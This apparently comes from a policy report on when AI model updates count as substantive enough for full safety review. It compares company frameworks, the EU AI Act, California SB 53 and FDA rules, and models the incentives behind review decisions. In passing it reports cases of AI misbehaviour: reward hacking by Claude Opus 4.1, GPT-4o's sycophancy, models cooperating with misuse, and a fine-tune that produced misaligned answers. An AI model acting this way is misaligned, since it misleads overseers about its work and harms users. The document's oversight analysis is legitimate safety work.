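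VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* and *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* reported these results from the company:

| Test | Subject | Previous R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 70% | 87.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| Aider | Editing code | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 8.5% | 17.7% |

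The share of wrong answers on the mathematics test fell by more than half, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam doubled. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning. The new version used an average of 23,000 tokens on each mathematics question, up from 12,000.

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and higher scores in mathematics don't show that a model has become less safe. But if someone had judged the January version safe because it was too weak at programming to help with some kind of attack, that judgement would have needed to be reviewed in May. "Minor" may have been a fair description of the engineering, but it didn't describe the effect. DeepSeek attributed the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on a large body of text.

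In other cases, such as "deepseek-chat", the name stays the same while the model changes. Anthropic and Google also offer names that point to whichever version is current. Only two of Abraham and Bucknall's nine providers published a list showing which dated version each such name referred to. Better naming would help customers but do little for the reviewer, because someone at the company chooses the name after deciding how important the change is. The name records that decision and can't be evidence for it.

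### Measuring behaviour

A company can avoid guessing about causes by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing their answers. If the answers differ by more than a set amount, the change goes to full review. Any reasonable threshold would have sent R1-0528 to review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI systems that American government agencies use. For example, if an update changed the approval rate for disability benefits by more than a threshold fixed in advance, the agency would normally have to give notice and explain the expected effects.

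Caputo looks at changes in reasoning, in effects on particular groups and in the model's basic structure, as well as at outcome rates, because those rates can stay the same while the basis for decisions changes. For example, a benefits model that gave most weight to claimants' work history might, after retraining, give most weight to medical evidence. It could approve the same share of claims, but claimants would need to prepare their cases differently. To detect changes in reasoning, he suggests comparing activity inside the model on a fixed set of cases before and after the update.

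Average scores can hide losses too, as they did with stop signs in Google's image-recognition service. A model that starts failing 50 questions and starts passing 50 others keeps the same score. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) demonstrates this problem in a case where the true values are known, and argues that whoever reports a result must keep as much detail as later decisions will need.

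Keeping the detail helps only with behaviour that somebody measured. In Ferrario's emergency department example, an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the vendor responds with a month of overnight updates. The vendor also adds constraints meant to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of how a patient's case would have had to differ to get a higher priority. Accuracy stays stable, and the vendor insists that the system is the same. But clinicians find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families, and many of them want a full and costly reassessment.

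Ferrario's case is an illustration, so it shows only that accuracy and usefulness can diverge. The vendor could start measuring the quality of explanations, but someone would first have to think of doing so. OpenAI, for example, had not included sycophancy in its release tests for GPT-4o.

### Whether the earlier evidence still applies

Asking whether the earlier safety evidence still applies comes closest to the definition of a substantive change, and it doesn't count large but harmless changes as substantive. In Ferrario's careful version of this test, an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of success in meeting them. By this criterion, the emergency system is probably a new system unless the vendor had provided for the fairness constraints and explanations beforehand, because they changed its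 requirements.

A reviewer can check the function and the requirements by reading documents. The level of success is harder to check because somebody has to measure it, and it is tempting to use a measurement the company already has. Suppose full review found that the old version rarely helped with cyberattacks, and a quick check finds that the new version scores the same on general programming. Both findings may be sound, but they don't establish that the new version rarely helps with cyberattacks, because the quick check didn't test how it responds to dangerous requests.

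Reynolds states the general principle that two inferences can each be justified while their combination is not. To combine them, an evaluator has to show that they match in the system tested, the people or cases covered, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or supply separate evidence to account for any differences. Reynolds gives the real example of legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations because of their design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

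The best way to find out whether the new version helps with cyberattacks is therefore to run the cyberattack evaluation on it. But that evaluation is part of the full review that the cosmetic label was meant to avoid. The label saves work only if the company chooses it before gathering the evidence that would justify it.

Some changes avoid this circularity. If a program confirms that the weights, instructions, settings and code are identical to those that reviewers tested, there is little reason to test them again. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from its contents, which lets evaluators check for an exact match. A redesigned menu could pass this check, but a shortened system prompt would fail it, and the result would not show whether the difference mattered.

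A quicker test could replace the full evaluation if the two nearly always agreed. But measuring how often the quicker test misses a substantive change requires running the full evaluation on changes that passed it. Full review is also imperfect, as the GPT-4o update showed, so agreement between the two tests would not prove that a change was cosmetic.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a company shortens its system prompt and tests the edit on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from recent conversations. A careful judge compares the old and new answers and finds that the edit made no important difference to any of them. This sounds like strong evidence that the change is cosmetic.

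Let p be the true share of conversations that the edit would alter. The probability of finding no altered answers among 3,000 is (1 − p)^3000. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, and it is almost exactly 0.001, or 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer. The test result is therefore consistent with an edit that alters 1,000 conversations a day in a service that handles a million.

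The true number may well be zero, but 3,000 prompts can't establish that. The company would need 300,000 clean comparisons to bring the limit down to ten conversations a day.

The calculation also depends on future conversations resembling the sample. A random sample can easily miss rare and dangerous requests. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none.

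Safety evaluations avoid this problem by using deliberately dangerous prompts, but small shifts still take many prompts to detect. Suppose the old version refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the new one refuses 97%, so harmful answers increase by half. With separate samples and the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the company needs about 3,800 prompts for each version. Even then, the test covers only the dangers that the company's staff thought to include.

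A comparison also usually finds some altered answers, as it did with Kaya's 8-bit copies. A reviewer who sees hundreds of them still has to judge which ones matter.

### Many small steps

Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering full review. Suppose a company fully reviews any update that lowers the refusal rate on dangerous requests by at least two percentage points. If ten updates in a row each lower it by 1.5 points, none reaches the threshold, but the refusal rate falls from 98% to 83%, and the share of dangerous requests that get a harmful answer rises from 2% to 17%. On a test of 500 prompts, each of the early drops would also be small enough to be explained by chance.

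Comparing every update with the baseline instead of the previous version corrects this. The second update would then show a fall of three points and go to full review. The company must repeat the measurement for each update, which is practical if the measurement is inexpensive. But behaviour the test doesn't measure can keep moving away from the baseline unnoticed.

Small changes add up more slowly when they go in random directions. If 100 updates each move some behaviour one unit in a random direction, many will cancel out, and the behaviour will typically end up about ten units (the square root of 100) from where it started. If all 100 move it in the same direction, it ends up 100 units away. A company that keeps trying to make answers shorter and cheaper is likely to be nearer the second case.

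Updates can also interact. Twenty updates form 190 pairs, and any pair might cause a problem that neither update causes alone. Comparing the updated system with the baseline tests all the updates together, but it can make the classification look arbitrary, because the update that pushes the total change past the threshold is labeled "substantive" even if it is the smallest of the twenty.

Schnurr suggests that EU regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, but should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies. Periodic checks would limit how long an accumulated change goes unnoticed, though they could not stop the first users from encountering it.

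### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall have made the most explicit recent attempt to draw a line. They object that governance rules rely on terms such as "material change" without clear behavioural thresholds, and they propose three kinds of trigger, each with a different consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a threshold on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
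| Drift | A shift beyond a threshold in answers to a large set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal's main strength is that it separates disclosure from re-evaluation. Engineers can apply the component trigger without judging a change's effects, so optimism can't lead them to misapply it, and logging a change takes little effort. Others could then examine a record of every prompt edit. The capability trigger applies to effects whatever their cause, and it would probably have caught R1-0528. Because the component trigger covers only the parts around the model, a quantized copy would be re-evaluated only if measurements detected its effects.

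The triggers don't remove the circularity, however, because a provider can't know whether an update has crossed a capability threshold until it has run the benchmarks and the safety test. Checking for a new dangerous capability is harder still, and may require the experts and red-teaming that make full review expensive. The hospital case would also remain a problem, because an update to System A might set off a trigger for System A, but the vendor of System C wouldn't have to do anything unless someone was monitoring System C for drift.

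Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative. They leave open which behaviours matter and how large a drift should count, because those are questions of value as well as measurement. They also warn that providers may optimise for the reference tests while their systems drift in other respects. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Abraham and Bucknall do not test the triggers on real updates, so their paper does not show how many harmless changes the triggers would flag or how many substantive ones they would miss.

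### The price of a bright line

A company can always draw a clear line without predicting an edit's effects if it is willing to treat some cosmetic changes as substantive. It could require full review for every change to the weights, instructions, filters, settings or code that affect an answer, and exempt only changes that leave all of these identical.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, helps to show the benefits and drawbacks of such a line. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, has its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content when a court judges what somebody did. Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

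On this reasoning, a company that makes a thousand changes a year has good grounds to prefer a rule, which it writes once, over a standard, which requires a careful judgement for every change. But Kaplow compares the costs of deciding, and here the larger cost is the review that follows the decision. Suppose full review of a change takes 20 person-days and ten of the thousand changes are substantive. Reviewing everything would take 20,000 person-days a year, or about 90 full-time staff, and 99% of that work would go to changes that didn't need it.

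The company could spend far less time on review by grouping its changes into one release a month. Twelve full reviews would take 240 person-days, and each would test the changes in combination. This may be the right policy for a system that changes rarely or whose failures could kill people. But a company can't leave a filter open to attack until the end of the month, so it would need an exception for urgent repairs. Someone would then have to decide whether an urgent repair was safe to release without full review, which is the decision the rule was meant to avoid.

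Caputo expects that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI in government. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. Neither measures the effect. Schnurr's paper also belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter obligations, although the paper states that its views are the author's own. The concern is still plausible for any company that updates its systems every day, because it would have to repeat the process so often.

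Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A company could therefore keep a rule but add detail to catch fewer harmless changes. It might exempt 8-bit quantization but not 4-bit, or prompt edits about tone but not those about medicine. Whoever writes the rule would have to know in advance which changes matter, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think they would. For example, two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies read like advice about tone.

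Fully reviewing every change is about as accurate as the review itself, but few companies have the resources to do it. Rules based on size, component or name are easy to apply, but they let substantive changes through. Nobody has yet found a method that is both easy to apply and accurate. Caputo concludes that whether a change is material is "necessarily a standard rather than a rule", which means that for most edits to a prompt, a filter or a model's weights, somebody has to judge before the evidence is available.

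## How company policies and laws draw the line

AI companies and lawmakers have written rules for deciding whether a change is substantive. Some set a numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, and anyone with the right records can check whether a change meets it. Others use a word such as "material" or "substantial". Under almost all of these rules, the company responsible for a change is the first to decide whether it is substantive.

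### Anthropic's fourfold threshold

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs models that might cause catastrophic harm, had one of the most precise company rules. Anthropic had to evaluate a model comprehensively if it was "notably more capable" than the last model evaluated that way. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a model met that description if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out the model's abilities had accumulated.

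Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A developer who doubles the computing power and also gets twice as much from each calculation increases effective compute fourfold.

Both criteria used the last model that Anthropic had fully assessed as the baseline, so small gains could add up. If every update raised effective compute by half, the third would reach 3.4 times the baseline, and the fourth would reach 5.1 times and trigger the evaluations. The six-month criterion required no measurement, so it could also catch accumulated changes whose effects nobody had noticed.

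Anthropic's staff still had to exercise some judgement. Biology and hacking tests don't measure computing power, so they had to decide how large a gain in scores corresponded to a fourfold increase. Nor could they measure six months' "worth" of fine-tuning by elapsed time alone, because a large team can do more in one month than a small team in three.

Anthropic applied the test to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after it published its assessment of Claude Opus 4, and found that the new model met neither criterion. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" in that case, but Anthropic still ran automated tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and autonomous work, along with shortened versions of its other safety evaluations.

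The shortened evaluations did find differences between the models. When Anthropic tested both with single English-language requests that broke its usage policy, the share of harmful answers fell from 2.7% for Opus 4 to 1.2% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had another AI model conduct 1,160 simulated conversations with each version, based on 290 scenarios such as an attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. In those conversations, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often. The absolute rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so only the comparison between the models is informative.

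Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in a task, for example by writing code that just prints the expected answer. The average rate was the same for both models, but Anthropic concluded from the worse results that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in this way in actual use.

These differences concern what the model tends to do, while the fourfold threshold measured what it can do. The differences were modest, and the clearest one was an improvement, so they don't show that Anthropic should have sent Opus 4.1 through full review. But if cooperation with misuse had risen by 25%, the model would still have been below the threshold, and Anthropic would have learned of the rise only because it ran tests that its policy did not require.

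### From numbers to words

Anthropic has since dropped this test. Its 2026 system cards compare a new model with the most capable existing model, because if the company has already assessed the risks of a stronger model, a weaker one should not add to them. This works better for capabilities than for behaviour. A small model may be less capable at chemistry than the company's best model and still refuse fewer dangerous questions about it. The comparison is also only as good as the assessment of the stronger model, so if the company tested that model lightly before release, it would be comparing one lightly tested model with another.

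Google DeepMind has also moved away from numerical triggers for evaluation. Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It assesses later versions of the model if it judges that they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

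OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release, deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable, and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The last category is difficult to apply in practice because engineers do not predict an unexpected increase, so such an update comes under the framework only if someone has measured its capabilities first.

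There are good reasons to define a substantive change in words rather than as a multiple of computing power. By DeepSeek's account, R1-0528 improved through post-training, which usually takes much less computing power than the initial training. A company that counted only raw computing power might have missed a change that anyone reading the test results would call material. But with a verbal standard, outsiders can't check the company's decision. A researcher with the right data could dispute a claim that effective compute had grown only threefold, but would find it much harder to prove that a company was wrong to call an improvement immaterial.

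### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Classifying a change as cosmetic or substantive has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters.

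Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The original wording of Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a substantially modified system to go through a new conformity assessment, even if only its current customer will keep using it.

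For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the only ones on the list that may need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. A company that sells recruitment software therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment. The company may also have decided earlier that the software was not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human recruiter. In that case the question of substantial modification never arises, although Schnurr notes that a market surveillance authority can reject the classification.

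The EU AI Act's wording about compliance is the hardest to apply. Under Article 3(23), a change must actually affect compliance to count as substantial on this ground. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Suppose a vendor replaces the language model inside its recruitment software with a newer one. Before testing, the vendor can't know whether the software is still accurate enough for older applicants. Under the recital, that possibility is enough to require a new assessment, whereas under the article the vendor must find out whether compliance has changed, which may take much of the testing that a new assessment would involve. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but the recital can't override it.

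Changes of purpose are sometimes easier to recognise. In the main version of Schnurr's recruitment example, the retailer's personnel department starts using the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they would probably be substantial. The classification is less clear if the retailer keeps the system as it is but uses it for every advertised job, when the vendor assessed it only for entry-level positions. The purpose is still to rank outside applicants, but a method that works for ranking shelf-stackers may not work for more specialised jobs such as accounting.

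The retailer would also acquire new duties. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must carry out the conformity assessment, often without knowing how the original company built the system. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 partly addresses this problem. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

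### The product law behind the definition

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, where it applies to machines as well as software. Schnurr describes the test in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product rules. A modified product counts as a new one if three conditions hold together:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
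- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the law provides for this, puts it into service.

If a vendor updates a filter to stop attackers from extracting personal data and creates no new hazard, the update is not substantial under the Blue Guide's test. The AI Act's definition has no such condition about risk. If the definition is read literally, a change that improves compliance also affects it, so the vendor might have to reassess a system because it had made the system safer. The text allows that reading, though a regulator might well reject it.

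The Blue Guide also allows a manufacturer doing a new assessment to skip tests on aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect. A software update may count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. An engineer can often tell which aspects of a bulldozer a modification will affect, since a new seat is unlikely to alter the brakes. This is much harder with a language model, because training it on computer code can change how it answers questions about philosophy.

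Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how companies should apply the definition of substantial modification. Those guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026, when Schnurr wrote, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early October. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could borrow from its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. That draft includes worked examples of software updates that count as substantial modifications and of updates that do not. The factors to consider include whether an update opens a new route of attack and whether it makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

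The Commission still has some time, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the definition unchanged. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This adds another threshold with different wording. A company with an old system will have to decide whether an update is significant enough to bring the system under the Act, and then whether each later update is substantial.

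It is also unclear whether a company must classify an update before giving it to some users in an A/B test. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". Schnurr points out that high-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests, while general-purpose models seem to have none. The company must classify the update first if an A/B test counts as a release, but if it counts as research, thousands of people may use the update before anyone has classified it.

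### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid some of these decisions by planning ahead, because a change that it foresaw in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

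A provider can therefore choose which future changes to cover in its initial assessment. Suppose two vendors sell identical recruitment systems. The first covers yearly retraining in its assessment, on condition that accuracy for every age group stays within three percentage points of the original figure and above the level needed for compliance. The second assesses only the version it is about to sell. A year later, both retrain their systems, and accuracy for applicants over 50 falls by two points in each. The first vendor can release the update under its plan, while the second has made an unplanned change and must work out whether it affects compliance, even though the effect on applicants is the same.

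The first vendor still had to make a judgement, but made it earlier, when someone decided that a fall of three points would be tolerable without knowing which applicants would lose out. One advantage is that the vendor set the limit before it had a finished update it wanted to release. But if the vendor assesses its own system, it may have set the limit without any outsider agreeing to it.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must ordinarily make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it introduces a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first judges whether a change could have such an effect. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also had statutory power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to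 develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of its review of the device. The manufacturer can then release later updates that follow the approved plan without a new submission.

The FDA approves the plan before the updated software exists, so it judges the intended change and the manufacturer's tests, and normally doesn't see the results before patients are affected. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes a case that illustrates the risk. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center used an AI tool to measure calcium in the heart's arteries on scans taken for lung cancer screening. More calcium generally means a higher risk of heart disease. The vendor replaced version 1.3 of the tool with version 1.4 throughout the system, under the FDA's framework for such plans. The vendor had added training data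 and promised better diagnostic performance and better detection of stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open.

Radiologists noticed a shift and ran both versions on scans from 110 patients:

| Measure | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known stents detected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average calcium score in patients without stents | 452.7 | 288.5 |

The vendor's claim about stents was correct. But the average calcium score also fell by 36% in patients without stents, so the tool's new ability to tell stents from calcium can't explain that fall. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to minimal, and one moved from severe to minimal. Doctors may use these categories to decide whether to prescribe preventive treatment, so the shift could affect a patient's care.

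The new version's lower scores may be correct. Syed Muhammad Awais Bukhari, who presented the study at a radiology conference in 2025, said that the new version underestimated calcium, but he was comparing it with the old version. Carey reports no comparison with a specialist's hand-measured scores, which would show which version was more accurate. The radiologists preferred version 1.3 in most cases, and Bukhari called that preference subjective. The evidence is a trade journalist's account of a conference talk about one hospital, and it contains at least one obvious error, describing the patients as 57% male and 53% female.

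Even so, the two versions can't both be right about the same scans. Either the old version had been overstating patients' risk or the new one was understating it, and either way the update changed what a doctor would conclude. The approved route let the change reach the hospital as an ordinary update. The hospital found the difference only because its radiologists checked, and it could not simply return to the old version. At the time of the report, it was still discussing with the vendor what to do.

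### General-purpose models

Article 3(23) is hard to apply to systems such as chatbots. Schnurr explains that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment or single intended purpose to compare a change with. A separate part of the AI Act covers the models inside these systems, and the Commission issued guidelines on it in July 2025. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding but a useful indication of how regulators will probably interpret the law.

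Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties, such as documenting the model and summarising the training data, then cover the modification. The duties are heavier if the Act treats the original model as posing systemic risk, meaning its abilities are advanced enough to threaten public safety or society on a large scale.

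The company applies this test to itself. This takes little judgement if it knows the size of the original training run, but many developers keep that figure secret. If the company can't find or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount, which is one third of 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and at the time expected few modifications to reach it.

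When a provider trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much computing power the provider uses. For the most advanced models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that explanation.

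The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, changes in how people use the model, and material changes in its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or the tools available to it. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change in the EU. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

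Because this test includes propensities, it covers more than capability. A signatory would have to consider a rise in reward hacking or in cooperation with misuse, even if the model's test scores stayed the same. The six-month requirement limits how long small changes can accumulate, much as Anthropic's former policy did. But between deadlines, the company itself decides whether it has reasonable grounds to think its explanation no longer holds, and a team that believes its change is cosmetic will not see such grounds.

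### "Substantially modified" in California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them.

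The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Two companies can therefore make the same change, reach different conclusions about whether it requires a new report, and both comply with the law. Once a company has published its criterion, however, a regulator or journalist can check whether the company followed it and ask why a rival's is stricter. This is harder if the criterion is vague, for example if a company writes only that it will report "significant" modifications and doesn't define "significant".

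Crossing California's threshold also requires a company to publish a report, but does not in itself require it to test the model. Publishing takes less work than a full review, so companies have less reason to avoid it, and users at least learn that the model has changed. But a company could comply by accurately reporting that it had run few new tests.

### One fine-tune under the different rules

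Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 6,000 short programming examples. Betley and colleagues used a dataset of this size when they made GPT-4o give misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The computing power can be estimated with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six is approximately the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

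Suppose the model has 32 billion weights and its developer originally trained it on 18 trillion tokens, close to the figures Alibaba has published for Qwen2.5-32B. If each example is 500 tokens long and the company goes through the data once, it trains the model on 3 million tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 6 × 32 billion × 3 million | 5.8 × 10^17 |
| Original training | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
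| One third of original training | 3.5 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The Commission's threshold is two million times the computation used in the fine-tune. A single modern data-centre chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second could do the fine-tune's arithmetic in 24 minutes, although the company would probably need several chips to hold the model in memory.

The assumptions would have to be extremely wrong to change this result. If the examples were four times as long and the company went through them three times, the fine-tune would still be more than 160,000 times too small. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so only the ratio of tokens matters. The company would need about 12 billion examples of this length to reach one third of the original 18 trillion tokens. If it didn't know the size of the original training run and used the lower of the two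 substitute thresholds, the fine-tune would be below that threshold by a factor of about 58,000.

Now suppose that the programming examples contain security flaws that nobody has noticed, and that the fine-tuned model gives some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Its capabilities remain about the same. The rules cover different kinds of system, so each row below assumes a system to which the rule applies:

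| Rule | Who decides | Before anyone tests for side effects | After tests find misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third guideline | The company that modifies the model | Below the line | Below the line |
| Anthropic's former test | Anthropic | Below the line, unless six months of fine-tuning has accumulated | No change |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | No new assessment | No new assessment, unless the company counts the behaviour as a new capability |
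| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI, with its Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases | Probably outside the framework | Possibly inside, if an earlier report no longer applies |
| EU Code of Practice | The company that signed it | No update, unless the company expects a material change | Updated report, if the case for acceptable risk no longer holds |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | The provider | Unclear, because the change "may affect" compliance | New conformity assessment, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
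| California's SB 53 | The developer | Depends on the developer's own criterion | Depends on the developer's own criterion |
| FDA rules | The manufacturer, within any plan that the FDA has approved | No submission if an approved plan covers the change | Probably a new submission, if the results breach the plan or could significantly affect safety |

The discovery doesn't change the result of either the one-third guideline or Anthropic's former test, because the fine-tune hardly changed the quantity each one measures. The guideline is meant to settle which company has a provider's duties, not which updates are dangerous. But a company that used the one-third line as its own safety test would have no reason to investigate further.

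The Code of Practice and Article 3(23) can lead to the right classification only after someone has found the misaligned answers. A team that has tested only the model's programming ability may honestly conclude that neither rule applies.

The numerical rules can also count a minor change as substantive, and their thresholds differ. Suppose another company trains the same 32-billion-weight model on a further 7 trillion tokens of ordinary text in languages the model already handles well, and its behaviour barely changes. The company becomes a provider under the Commission's guidelines because the added training is more than one third of the original. But the total computing power used in training has grown by a factor of only 1.4, far below the fourfold increase in Anthropic's former test. If training methods stayed the same, a developer would need nine times as much additional training to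 cross Anthropic's threshold as to cross the Commission's.

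## How the cost of review moves the classification

Inside a company, the team that wants to release a change may also decide how to label it. That team does much of the work of a full review and has to wait for the result. If it skips the full review and the change proves harmful, most of the damage falls on users and the rest of the company. A simple cost model can illustrate how far this imbalance might shift the labels. Its figures are invented because companies don't publish real ones.

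### Who pays for a review and who pays for a mistake

Let C be the cost of a full review, L the loss from releasing a substantive change without one, and p the probability that a particular change is substantive. Assume for now that full review always prevents the loss. Skipping the review then costs the company pL on average, so the company should review when pL is greater than C:

p > C / L

The team pays all of C, in staff time and delay, but bears only a share s of the loss. From its point of view, a review is worthwhile only when psL is greater than C:

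p > C / (sL)

If a review costs $50,000, a missed substantive change costs $5 million and the team bears a tenth of that loss, the company's threshold is 1% and the team's is 10%. Suppose the company makes 400 changes a quarter, in three groups:

| Number of changes | Chance that each is substantive | Expected substantive changes | Best route for the company | Best route for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
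| 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 | Light route | Light route |
| 80 | 4% | 3.2 | Full review | Light route |
| 20 | 30% | 6.0 | Full review | Full review |

The company would want 100 full reviews, but the team asks for 20. Expected misclassifications rise from 1.5 to 4.7 a quarter, or from 14% to 44% of all substantive changes. The team saves $4 million on reviews and adds $16 million to the company's expected losses. The team bears only $1.6 million of those losses, so it still gains $2.4 million.

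Each of the 80 medium-risk changes has a 96% chance of being cosmetic, so an engineer who honestly picks the likelier label will call every one of them cosmetic. By the same reasoning, she would call the 20 riskiest changes cosmetic too. But a missed substantive change costs a hundred times as much as an unnecessary review, and an engineer doesn't account for that difference if she fills out a form based only on which label is more likely to be right.

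The company could narrow the gap without making the team bear the whole loss. If the team's share rose to just over 25%, its threshold would fall below 4% and it would send the 80 changes to full review. The company could get the same result by paying enough of each review from a central budget to bring the team's cost below $20,000. But a central budget wouldn't remove the delay, which may be the larger part of the cost.

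Full review can also fail, as it did with the GPT-4o update. If it catches only half of the substantive changes it examines, the thresholds double to 2% and 20%, which gives the team a better argument for avoiding review. Neither side would choose differently for these 400 changes, but expected misses would be 6.1 with the company's choices and 7.7 with the team's.

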